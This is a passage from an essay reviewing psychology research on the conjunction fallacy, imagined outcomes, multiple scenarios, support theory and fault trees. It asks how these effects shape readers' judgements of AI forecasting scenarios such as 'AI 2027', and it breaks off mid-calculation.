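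For example, suppose the automated coder is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2031 or 2038, so the median is 2031. AGI is then equally likely to follow in the same year, one year later or six years later, so the median wait is one year. If the wait doesn't depend on when the automated coder arrives, AGI has nine equally likely arrival years.

| Automated coder arrives | AGI the same year | AGI one year later | AGI six years later |
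|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2028 | 2029 | 2034 |
| 2031 | 2031 | 2032 | 2037 |
| 2038 | 2038 | 2039 | 2044 |

The median of the nine years is 2034. The two median dates are three years apart, although the median wait is one year. A long delay at either stage is enough to make AGI late, so the median date for AGI is later than the typical wait would suggest.

The effect depends on how closely the two stages are linked. If the shortest wait always followed the earliest coder and the longest wait always followed the latest, only 2028, 2032 and 2044 would be possible, and the median AGI date would be 2032, one year after the coder's. Lifland thinks the two stages are strongly linked, because an early automated coder would suggest that AI progress needs less computing power and fewer new ideas than expected, but his numbers imply that the link is far from perfect.

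A storyline that put each milestone at Lifland's median date would therefore show AI taking three years to get from automated coding to AGI, more than twice his median estimate for that step.

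## Why do detailed stories seem more likely than they are?

Adding an event to a storyline can't make it more probable, but it often makes it more convincing. The best-known evidence comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), in which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman describe dozens of problems they gave to more than 3,000 people.

Tversky and Kahneman's most famous problem is about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

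The two psychologists attributed this to what they called the representativeness heuristic. People judge how well Linda matches their picture of a typical member of each group instead of estimating a probability, and she looks more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller. When the question described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the conjunction rule.

### The forecasters in Istanbul

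The paper that describes the Linda problem also includes experiments on forecasts. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year.

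The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. Answers to a second question at the congress showed the same pattern, as did answers to a question that 245 Canadian students had been asked in April. The averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high guesses.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added event | Who answered | Outcome alone | With the added event |
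|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet break in relations | Russian invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California causes it | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

On the Poland question, the forecasters' average probability for an invasion and a break in relations was 3.4 times their average for a break with or without an invasion. The inconsistency is larger than 3.4 times, because a break could also happen without an invasion. If the forecasters thought a break had a 50% chance of coming with an invasion, they should have rated a break twice as probable as the two events together. Their averages would then be off by a factor of nearly seven.

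Expertise didn't help doctors either. Tversky and Kahneman described patients to 103 internal medicine specialists and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Doctors tended to rank having both symptoms above having paralysis alone. Across five such cases, an average of 91% made this mistake.

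### Each reader sees one version

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. The contradiction appears only in a comparison of the two groups' answers. The advantage of this between-groups design is that nothing alerts people to the comparison.

People with statistical training can often correct themselves when they see both versions side by side. Only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated the feminist bank teller as more likely than the bank teller. But training made no difference when separate groups each saw a list with only one of the two descriptions. Tversky and Kahneman thought the separate lists were closer to real life, where a political analyst or a judge concentrates on one event and has no reason to look for a simpler one that includes it. Readers of *AI 2027* are in the same position,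 because they aren't given a version without the theft of the model and the whistleblower to compare it with.

The design can't show which group was wrong. The 0.47% estimate may have been too high, or the 0.14% estimate may have been too low because forecasters given the bare question never thought of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that something like this explained the smaller effect on the oil question, since anyone who imagines a large fall in oil consumption will probably think of high prices anyway. So a detailed story may remind readers of a real possibility they had overlooked, but they may still overrate the particular route it describes.

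### Why the extra detail persuades

Representativeness explains the Linda result better than the Poland result. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that in forecasts, the added event persuades people by supplying a cause. They tested this by asking students about a Mr F., chosen at random from a health survey, and 58% judged "he has had a heart attack and is over 55" more probable than "he has had a heart attack". In another version, the longer option was that Mr F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr G. was over 55, and only 29% made the error.

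That result also counts against a simpler explanation, that people roughly average the probabilities of the parts, so that adding a likely detail to an unlikely one raises their estimate. Being over 55 is equally probable for Mr F. and Mr G., so people who averaged would make the error equally often with both. Averaging also can't explain why 48% of participants thought a student runner was more likely to both run a fast second half-mile and finish the mile in under four minutes than to do either one. An average is never higher than both of the numbers averaged. Averaging may still explain some of the errors that remained with Mr G.

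Adding a motive can make an event seem more likely, just as adding a cause can. One group of students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman by likelihood, including that he had killed an employee. A second group saw the same list, except that it said he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. In the first group, 23% ranked the killing as more likely than drug addiction, compared with 50% in the second, even though the second version excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence.

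People may be answering a different question. They may read "an invasion and a break in relations" as "a break in relations, if there is an invasion", which could well have a high probability. Tversky and Kahneman checked this explanation with percentages from the health survey. The students who gave a higher figure for "over 55 and has had a heart attack" than for heart attacks alone put the combination at 45% on average. Other students, asked directly what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, said 59%. This suggests the first group was not just answering the conditional question, though the high conditional figure may have raised their estimates. Tversky and Kahneman report no such check for Poland, so this explanation is harder to rule out there.

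*On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy* (Tentori, Crupi and Russo, 2013) offers another explanation, that people commit the fallacy because the evidence supports the added detail. Evidence supports a claim if it raises the claim's probability, so a claim can be probable without being supported. Linda almost certainly owns a pair of shoes, for example, but nothing in her description makes this more likely. Her description does make it more likely that she is a feminist. If people average probabilities or make random errors, they should commit the fallacy more often as the added detail becomes more probable. In four studies that varied probability and support separately, support explained the errors better than probability did.

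Psychologists and philosophers still disagree about this. Three experiments in Schupbach's *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?* (2012) tested an earlier version of the account and suggested that support had at most a weak influence. Tentori and Crupi replied in *How the conjunction fallacy is tied to probabilistic confirmation* (2012) that his results did not undermine their account, and they added new data. Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues defend a rival theory that uses mathematics from quantum physics.

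For scenario writers, the most useful distinction in this debate is between details that are almost certain and details that evidence seems to support. If Tentori and colleagues are right, adding that people in 2028 still complain about the weather does little to make a scenario more credible. A detail that recent news seems to support, such as AI agents taking over more of the work at AI companies, adds more credibility, even if it is much less certain.

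### Did people misunderstand the question?

The main objection is that many participants reasoned sensibly about a question the experimenters hadn't meant to ask. "Probable" has several everyday meanings, including "plausible" and "believable". *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) argues that people choose among these meanings by assuming that whatever a speaker tells them is relevant. If "probable" is meant mathematically, the description of Linda is irrelevant to the comparison, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. So people look for a meaning that makes the description relevant.

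To test this, they asked 18 students in Munich to solve the Linda problem and then explain the word "probability" to an imaginary foreigner. Fifteen broke the conjunction rule, and 12 of those 15 gave the word no mathematical meaning. In a second study, students first rated how typical Linda was of each group, so her description had a use before they were asked about probability. The share who broke the rule fell from 88% to 59%, and among students who also thought aloud it fell from 82% to 27%.

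Asking about numbers of people changed the answers most. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, none of 20 students broke the rule in one study and 3 of 23 did in another. Tversky and Kahneman had already found a similar effect with a question about heart attacks, where errors fell from 65% to 25% when they asked about 100 men. They believed that counting people makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other. But when Hertwig and Gigerenzer kept the 200 women and asked for the probability that one of them, picked at random, was a bank teller, 67% still made the error. That suggests the word "probability" matters a great deal, although each version had only about two dozen participants.

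Avoiding the word "probability" doesn't always remove the error. In a dice game with a $25 prize, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to bet on a sequence of colours, without mentioning probability. Of those who played for real money, 65% bet on a sequence that contained a shorter one on offer, so the shorter one would have won whenever theirs did. Critics replied that players might have thought the order of the colours didn't matter. Rewards for correct answers help a little. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 3,276 people, found that rewards raise the odds of a correct answer by about 40%.

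The objection is strong for Linda and weaker for the forecasters. They had no character sketch whose relevance they needed to rescue, and they chose from a scale of percentages. It is hard to believe that professional forecasters took "0.5%" as a measure of how good a story was. (The students who made the error 67% of the time were giving numerical estimates too, so the scale alone doesn't settle it.)

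### Two opponents and a referee

Kahneman and Hertwig then designed experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, in what *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) calls an "adversarial collaboration". One group estimated how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, and another estimated how many were feminist bank tellers. This combined the wording that had worked for Hertwig with the separate groups that Kahneman thought essential.

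Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed most about the word "and". If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, most of the guests will be only one or the other. Hertwig suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" in the same way, which would make it correct to give a larger number for that group than for bank tellers. He expected the effect to disappear with the clumsier phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", while Kahneman expected it to remain.

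Kahneman and Hertwig were both partly right. In the first experiment, participants also judged one unrelated category, high school teachers, and the effect appeared with both phrases. Hertwig then proposed removing that category, and the effect vanished with his phrase, which Kahneman called a complete surprise. For the third experiment, Kahneman added five extra categories and asked participants to rank them all first. The effect again appeared with both phrases.

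Twenty years later, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test online with 1,032 people and no extra categories. The study's plan was registered in advance, and its groups were more than twice as large as the original ones.

| Average number out of 100 people like Linda | First experiment: one extra category | Second: none | Third: five | Chandrashekar and colleagues: none |
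|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bank tellers" | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| "Bank tellers and feminists" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| "Bank tellers and are feminists" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

In 2001, Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman accepted that people overcome it under some conditions. The newer results support Kahneman's view of the wording, because both phrases roughly doubled the estimate even without extra categories.

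But the effect didn't appear for every character. Both teams also asked about James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family. In the replication, people estimated that 18 in 100 men like James were Republicans and that 15 in 100 were Republicans and artists. "Artist" fits James well, so representativeness would predict a higher second number. The effect may have been absent because "Republican" and "artist" seem to clash. Tversky and Kahneman had noticed that few people make the error when the parts are hard to combine, as with a man who is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby.

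Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, compared judgements about people with a game that leaves much less room for misunderstanding. A single player wins by drawing a blue poker chip from a bag. A team of two wins only if both members draw a blue chip, and one of them draws from a bag with the same mix as the single player's. The team can't have the better chance, but some adults bet on it, and those adults also tended to make errors about people. Misreading the word "probability" is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the paper's last study, with 76 adults, thinking aloud reduced errors about people but not about chips. In Hertwig and Gigerenzer's research, thinking aloud on its own had made almost no difference.

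### From one detail to a whole story

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and writes about the dangers of AI, applied these experiments to futurists in his essay *Burdensome Details*. He warned that they might write "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories", in which a few well-supported claims make many unsupported ones seem credible. He recalled meeting someone captivated by a theory that universes reproduce through black holes because advanced civilisations make them. Yudkowsky pointed out that universes are more likely to reproduce at all than to reproduce for that reason. Evidence that they reproduce is not evidence that advanced civilisations are the cause.

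He recommended asking of every detail how anyone could know it. If a story has China breaking a treaty on nanotechnology, for example, a reader would ask how anyone could know it would be China. This is good advice, and the conjunction rule is enough to justify it, but not to support his psychological claim. He wrote that experiments had "nailed down the standard interpretation" of the fallacy, which is too strong given the disputes over wording, support and James. The Istanbul results do show that one plausible cause can make a one-sentence forecast look more probable, even to professionals.

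A scenario has many more details than that, and the effect can't keep growing with each one. If every added event made a story seem 1.4 times as probable, as the earthquake did for the flood, a story that began at 5% would pass 100% with the ninth event, so the effect must shrink or reverse at some point. Yudkowsky thought the forecasters should have cut their estimates by a factor of at least four, but that figure comes from the Poland question, where the starting probability was tiny. Added detail couldn't have that large an effect on an event that already seems 40% likely, because four times 40% is more than 100%.

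The kind of detail probably matters more than the number of details. The central events of an AI scenario usually cause one another, as when AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The heart-attack experiment suggests that causal links like these are especially persuasive. Other details could make the story seem less likely. A reader who knows Washington well may find one political event so implausible that they doubt the rest of the story. The random shocks that Lifland wished *AI 2027* had included would have no cause within the story and little support from the news, so they might make the scenario seem less likely while making it more like a real future.

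A commenter on *Burdensome Details* also defended detailed futures as claims that "something like this" will happen, but warned that some readers will mistake the invented details for the claim itself. The experiments measured only how probable people found the story they read. The forecasters who read about Poland never had to estimate the overall probability of a break in relations, whatever the cause. That estimate is closer to what a reader takes away from *AI 2027* after forgetting the plot and remembering that AGI might come soon.

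## Does reading or imagining one future make people expect it?

In some experiments, people who imagined an outcome, or explained how it could come about, then thought it more likely than other people did. Unlike the conjunction fallacy, this effect doesn't depend on added detail. The outcome can be as simple as "Carter wins the election", so a scenario writer can't avoid the effect just by leaving out details.

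### Picturing an outcome

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, the reward for a good season, but the effect didn't appear in predictions of how many games the team would win.

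In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Imagining something can also affect what people do. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. That result is harder to apply to scenarios, because imagining a product's benefits may simply make people want it, and they can then buy it, whereas readers of an AI scenario can't bring about AGI by deciding to have it.

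Explaining an outcome has a similar effect. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 study in which Ross and colleagues gave people detailed case histories of psychiatric patients. The participants wrote down why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but rated it as more likely afterwards.

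A higher estimate isn't always a mistake, because someone who finds it easy to explain how a team could win may have learned something about the team. But Hirt and Markman's first experiment shows that such learning can't fully explain the higher estimates. They gave students notes on a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, including each one's answers on a test of how much risk they liked to take. Both firefighters had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the notes contained no evidence that risk-taking helps or hurts.

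Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, and others explained why they might make worse ones. All the students then rated the true relationship on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 13 (strongly positive), with 7 meaning no relationship. Students who had explained nothing gave an average rating of 8.2, compared with 10.1 for those who had explained why risk-takers do better and 5.9 for those who had explained why they do worse. The last two groups had the same notes, and they can't both have been right.

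### Why an explanation commits people to it

Carroll asked some participants to explain the event as well as imagine it, but explaining it made no further difference. Carroll concluded that people judge an event as more likely when it comes to mind easily, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. If so, anything that makes an outcome easier to imagine should make it seem more likely.

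The psychologist Koehler offered a different account in a review of such studies, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). To explain a possibility, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it accounts for what they know. The assumption changes how they see the problem, how they weigh the evidence and what further information they look for. They then find that the possibility fits the evidence well and become more confident in it, without checking whether other possibilities might fit equally well.

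For example, someone who has assumed that AGI arrives in 2028 will see a new data centre as a step on the way. They are less likely to ask whether companies would also be building data centres in a world where AGI arrives in 2045. (They probably would.)

Koehler argued that any task in which people treat a possibility as true makes them more confident in it. If so, scenario writers are at greater risk of this than their readers. Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 essay by assuming that each year had gone as described and asking what would follow, which is very close to the instructions in these experiments. Hirt and Markman also mention research in which people who had explained a theory were still more confident in it a week later, and the *AI 2027* team worked on its story for more than a year. Yet Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2027 to 2028 during that time, so working on a story doesn't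 necessarily fix its date in the writer's mind. Nobody knows what his median would have been if he had spent the time on something else.

### Does a second outcome undo the effect?

Kokotajlo proposes countering overconfidence in one story by publishing more stories. The best support for this comes from the rest of Hirt and Markman's research, in which some participants explained two outcomes instead of one.

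In the firefighter experiment, these students explained two of three possibilities: that risk-takers do better, that they do worse, or that risk-taking makes no difference. Their average ratings were between 8.2 and 8.9 for every pair and order, and none differed significantly from the 8.2 average of students who had explained nothing. Students who had explained only "worse" averaged 5.9, and those who had explained only "no difference" averaged 8.1. If explaining both had simply averaged these ratings, the result would have been about 7, but it was above 8.

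Hirt and Markman then tested a prediction about a real event. In May and June 1993, early in the season, they recruited 115 people who followed baseball and gave them information about the seven teams in one division. Most participants explained how the Montreal Expos might finish first, and some then explained how another team might. Everyone estimated the probability that the Expos would win the division.

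| What participants explained | Average probability that the Expos finish first |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| The Expos winning | 69% |
| The Expos, then the St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| The Expos, then a team of their own choice | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Florida Marlins | 64% |

Explaining how a second team could win removed the effect, unless that team was the Marlins, who were in their first season. New teams usually do terribly. When people explained an outcome they found implausible, they remained about as convinced of the first one as if they had never considered an alternative.

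The participants also ranked all seven teams. Those who had explained only an Expos victory ranked the Philadelphia Phillies about third on average. Those who then explained a Cardinals or Cubs victory ranked the Phillies about second, though nobody had asked them to explain a Phillies victory. The Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it. So explaining one plausible alternative had led people to notice another, though a scenario writer couldn't reasonably expect a second branch to do the same.

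This experiment can support only limited conclusions, partly because each group had only about 19 people. Also, an estimate that returns to 46% only matches what people believe when nobody has asked them to explain anything, and that belief may itself be wrong. The participants who explained nothing ranked the Phillies about as high as the Expos, but giving both teams a 46% chance leaves only 8% for the other five. Asking only about the Expos may by itself have raised the estimate.

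The Marlins result suggests a problem with *AI 2027*, whose slowdown ending relies on a lot of luck. A reader who finds that ending as unlikely as the Marlins winning the title may be just as confident in the race ending as if the scenario had no other ending.

Both endings also share the same date for the arrival of AGI, so neither is an alternative to 2027. Another of Hirt and Markman's experiments suggests that this might matter less than it seems. They gave 548 students facts about an upcoming game between two invented high school football teams. Students who explained only a convincing win by one team favoured that team in their predictions. The effect disappeared when students explained both a convincing win and a narrow win by the same team. Their memory of the facts still favoured that team more than the memory of students who had explained nothing, so the change in their predictions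 didn't come from a more balanced memory. Perhaps two versions of a 2027 story would also remind readers that the future is open, but an experiment about a football game is weak evidence for that.

Other studies suggest that alternatives are less reliable than this. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) reports that in an earlier version of the firefighter experiment (Anderson, 1982), a second explanation reduced the bias but did not remove it. Litchfield and Fan's own experiments used a case about employees stealing food from a burger chain and gave participants no list of possible answers. Asking for several explanations made people more willing to look for information before they acted. But there were also signs that people with more than one good explanation felt they didn't need more data.

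Asking people to estimate the likelihood of every possible outcome may not help either. In ten studies by Hu and Simmons (2019), people who did this usually became more overconfident. These results may differ from Hirt and Markman's because giving an outcome a number takes much less thought than working out how it could happen.

### Scenarios that someone else has written

Participants in the baseball experiment had to invent their own explanations, whereas readers of a published scenario are given one. Experiments that used ready-made scenarios have produced less encouraging results.

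In 1987, Schnaars and Topol gave people past figures to forecast from, along with an optimistic scenario, a pessimistic one and one in between. The scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate. *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) describes that result and reports a worse one from its own experiment. For the experiment, 68 business students forecast next week's demand for six phones and tablets from graphs of the previous 20 weeks. Some saw only the graphs, while others also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product.

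The demand figures were random variation around 125 units, so the best possible forecast was always 125. Students without scenarios missed it by 17 units on average. Students who read mildly optimistic and pessimistic scenarios missed by 24, and those who read extreme ones missed by 23. (Commercial forecasting software missed by 11.)

The likely reason is that the two scenarios didn't cancel out. If demand had just risen, students seemed to pay attention to the optimistic scenario and discount the pessimistic one, and if it had just fallen they did the opposite. They then mistook noise for a trend. Someone who reads a fast and a slow AI scenario in the week an impressive new model comes out might likewise focus on the fast one and treat the slow one as already out of date.

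The pairs of scenarios also did not make the students less confident. Goodwin and colleagues asked how likely demand was to fall within 5% of each forecast, and used the answers to calculate how much variation the students expected. For the products whose demand varied most, the true standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 25 units, but every group's answers implied only about 5 or 6.

This experiment was a hard test for scenarios, because nothing in them could have improved a forecast of random numbers. A good AI scenario, by contrast, contains real information about chips, companies and research. But the experiment shows that reading both an optimistic story and a pessimistic one doesn't automatically leave a reader's expectations in the middle.

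Reading two stories can also change how people interpret each one. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* describes two experiments on product demand and a stock market index in which people's forecasts for a best or worst case depended on whether they had seen the opposite scenario. In principle, a forecast of how many people would lose their jobs if AI progressed quickly shouldn't depend on whether the forecaster has also read about slow progress.

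### Experts and thirty-year investments

Most of these participants were students with nothing at stake. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) studied company executives, government planners and other specialists at three workshops run with American transport agencies. The agencies told these experts they would use their advice on which roads, railways, ports and other projects to pay for over the next 30 years.

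Each expert read one scenario in advance and spent part of the day discussing it with others who had read it. After lunch, everyone watched videos of the other scenarios and heard how each investment had fared in them. The experts answered the same questions before seeing any scenario, after working with one, and after hearing about them all.

Working with a single scenario influenced experts' judgements at a workshop for an ocean port. They changed 288 of 404 judgements afterwards. Where their group had found investments useful in the scenario, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. Where the group had found investments wasteful, 69% of the changed judgements became less favourable, compared with 53% of all changed judgements. Experts changed only 37% of the judgements they had been certain of beforehand.

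After spending a few hours imagining one future, the experts shifted their advice about the next 30 years towards the investments that future would need. This looks like the effect Carroll found, but it might be something else. Phadnis and colleagues didn't ask the experts how probable they thought the scenario was, and an expert may have come to favour a rail line after learning of a new use for it. The experts' own votes also decided which investments were classed as useful or wasteful, so some agreement between those votes and their changes of mind is unsurprising.

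After the experts heard about all the scenarios, their average confidence was almost exactly what it had been at the start. On a scale where 1 means certainty, it went from 0.811 to 0.814 at the port. At a state transport department, they were "highly certain" of 158 of their 343 judgements before and 157 after. At each workshop, they changed more than half of their judgements, either in the advice itself or in how sure they were of it, but the increases and decreases in confidence cancelled out.

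In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose among investment strategies, which is more useful for a planner to know about than their confidence. The strategies ranged from building specific projects to setting money aside and deciding later. The experts chose the least flexible strategy 65% of the time before seeing the scenarios and 50% of the time afterwards. Choosing more flexibility is a sensible response to seeing several futures, and people can do it without becoming less sure of their opinions. But none of the workshops had a control group, so some of the changes may have come from a day of discussion or from answering the same questions twice.

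### Why the studies disagree

Two older studies reached opposite conclusions about whether scenarios make people more confident in their forecasts. Schoemaker found in 1993 that MBA students gave wider ranges for business figures, such as their market share, after working with scenarios. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, tested the common belief that using several scenarios prevents overconfidence in any one forecast. According to Phadnis and colleagues, the psychology students in that study became more confident in forecasts of figures such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population, whether they had used one scenario or more.

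| Study | Participants | Compared with | Confidence after several scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker | MBA students | The same people beforehand | Lower |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | Psychology students | A group without scenarios | Higher |
| Goodwin and colleagues | Business students | A group without scenarios | About the same |
| Phadnis and colleagues | Transport experts | The same people beforehand | About the same |

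Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the older results may differ because only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, or because Schoemaker's students chose issues they knew well. Familiarity seems to matter, since Hirt and Markman found that explaining an Expos victory had less effect on people who knew more about baseball.

"Confidence" also means different things in these studies. People can be confident that one outcome will happen, confident that their own estimate is good, or confident enough to give a narrow range. Each can change without the others. In the firefighter experiment, a second explanation brought the ratings back to normal without making students less sure of their ratings. A reader of several AI scenarios could likewise lower their probability for AGI in 2027 while feeling better informed.

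The studies also made different comparisons, which probably matters most for scenario writers. Hirt and Markman compared people who had considered two outcomes with people who had considered one. Every study in the table compared people who had seen scenarios with people who hadn't, or with the same people before they had. One story may raise people's confidence and a second may lower it only part of the way, so two stories could be better than one but worse than none. A writer who has already decided to publish a scenario needs to know only whether adding a second storyline helps. The evidence that it does is fairly good when the alternative is plausible and people work it out for themselves, but much weaker when they only read it.

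### What about readers of AI scenarios?

None of these experiments used an AI scenario. Their participants predicted elections, ball games, sales and the usefulness of railways, and often saw a short list of possible outcomes. There is no such list for the date of AGI, and most readers know less about AI companies than the baseball fans knew about baseball. Both differences suggest a single AI story could have a larger effect than the baseball experiment found. But many people already have firm opinions when they read AI scenarios, and the transport experts who were certain beforehand changed their views the least.

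*AI 2027*'s large readership and the headlines that treated its date as a deadline show that people noticed the year, not that they came to expect AGI by then. A reader can remember 2027 and still think it absurd. Even a survey showing that readers expect AGI sooner than other people would be weak evidence that the scenario changed their minds, because people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to read a long scenario about it.

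A proper test would give everyone the same facts about chips, spending and recent AI systems, then randomly assign them to four groups. One group would read a story in which AGI arrives in 2028, another would read one in which it arrives in 2045, a third would read both, and a fourth would read neither. If the forecasts of the two groups that read a single story moved in opposite directions, the difference would have to come from the stories, as it came from the explanations in the firefighter experiment. The group that read both would show whether a second story helps people who merely read it. The researchers would need to ask about a range of years, not only 2028, because asking about one date can make it seem more likely. They should also ask again a month later, when readers have forgotten most of the plot.

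## Can adding branches inflate probabilities too?

Giving every reasonable future its own branch can inflate probabilities too, even if the writer does it to keep a single ending from seeming too likely. When people judge many branches one at a time, the probabilities they give often add up to well over 100%. If they instead divide 100% among the branches in front of them, they tend to leave too little for the futures nobody has described.

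### Judging descriptions instead of events

Tversky, who devised the Linda problem with Kahneman, offered an explanation with Koehler in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "She died of natural causes" and "she died of heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" describe the same deaths, but people may judge the second description more probable. Listing the particular ways a general event could happen is called unpacking.

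The theory has a simple formula. If exactly one of two descriptions, A and B, must be true, the judged probability of A is:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s stands for support, the strength of the evidence a person finds or remembers for a description. Suppose "AI progress slows before 2030" has a support of 1 for some reader and "AI progress does not slow" has a support of 4. The reader then gives a slowdown a probability of 1/5, or 20%. If a list of possible causes raises the support for a slowdown to 2, its probability rises to 2/6, or 33%, although the reader has learned nothing about how AI is progressing. If a list of ways progress could continue then raises the support for "does not slow" from 4 to 6, the probability of a slowdown falls to 2/8, or 25%.

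For an event that divides into two cases that can't both happen, the theory assumes:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the cases in a single question can make an event seem more likely, and asking for a separate probability for each case can raise the total further.

In one of the original experiments, Stanford students considered a person chosen at random from Americans who had died the previous year. Some estimated the probability that the person had died of natural causes, and their average was 58%. Others gave separate estimates for heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and any other natural cause (33%), which add up to 73%. The gap was larger for unnatural causes, which averaged 32% as a single category but totaled 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately.

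More than nine in ten American deaths are natural. The unpacked answer was therefore closer to the truth for natural causes and further from it for unnatural causes. As with the Istanbul forecasts, we can't tell from the gap alone which answer to trust.

Tversky and Koehler also found that when people judge two descriptions against each other, the probabilities add up to about 100%, but with three or more the total is higher. The excess is smaller when people estimate how many cases out of a large number fall into each category, and larger when the same evidence fits several descriptions. For example, news that a company has cancelled a data centre fits stories about electricity shortages, nervous investors and weak demand, so a reader who judges the three stories separately may raise the probability of each.

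### The branches nobody drew

Engineers use fault trees, which are diagrams that list the ways a system can fail. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) describes an experiment with a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants divided the failures among the branches, so each person's percentages had to add up to 100%.

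Students who saw the full tree put 8% of failures under "all other problems" and a combined 39% under the starting system, ignition and vandalism. Another group saw a tree without those three branches. Failures from those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. The students gave most of the missing 39 points to the branches they could still see. Experienced garage mechanics also allowed too little for the missing branches, though they presumably knew about those causes.

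Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting one branch into two made the type of failure it covered seem more important. Adding detail to the branches without splitting them had only small effects.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people neglect "all other problems". People may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. All three seem possible for readers of an AI scenario, and the last may be especially likely if well-known experts wrote it.

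### The pull towards equal shares

Another possible reason is that people start by giving every event on a list the same probability and then adjust too little, as Fox and Clemen (2005) proposed in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*. With two branches the starting point is 50% each, and with five it is 20%. The answer therefore depends on how whoever wrote the list divided the possibilities. Fox and Clemen found a weaker effect among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. They argued that explanations like the three that Russo and Kolzow tested couldn't fully account for it.

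The wording of a question can have the same effect even without a list. People asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week may think of two possibilities, yes and no, but if they are asked whether the hottest day next week will be Sunday, they are more likely to think of seven. Fox and Rottenstreich reported in 2003 that the first kind of wording produced higher probability estimates. A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supported the general effect but found that it depended on context more than expected.

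One way to model this is as a weighted average of what a person believes about an event and an equal share, an approach that *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses to look for ways of reducing the bias. For example, take a reader whose underlying belief is that a slowdown before 2030 has a 20% chance, and suppose equal shares have a weight of 40% in the reader's answers. If a scenario has one branch with a slowdown and one without, the reader gives the slowdown:

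0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32%

Now suppose the scenario has four slowdown branches, each with a different cause and an underlying probability of 5%, and still only one branch without a slowdown. An equal share is now 20%, so each slowdown branch gets:

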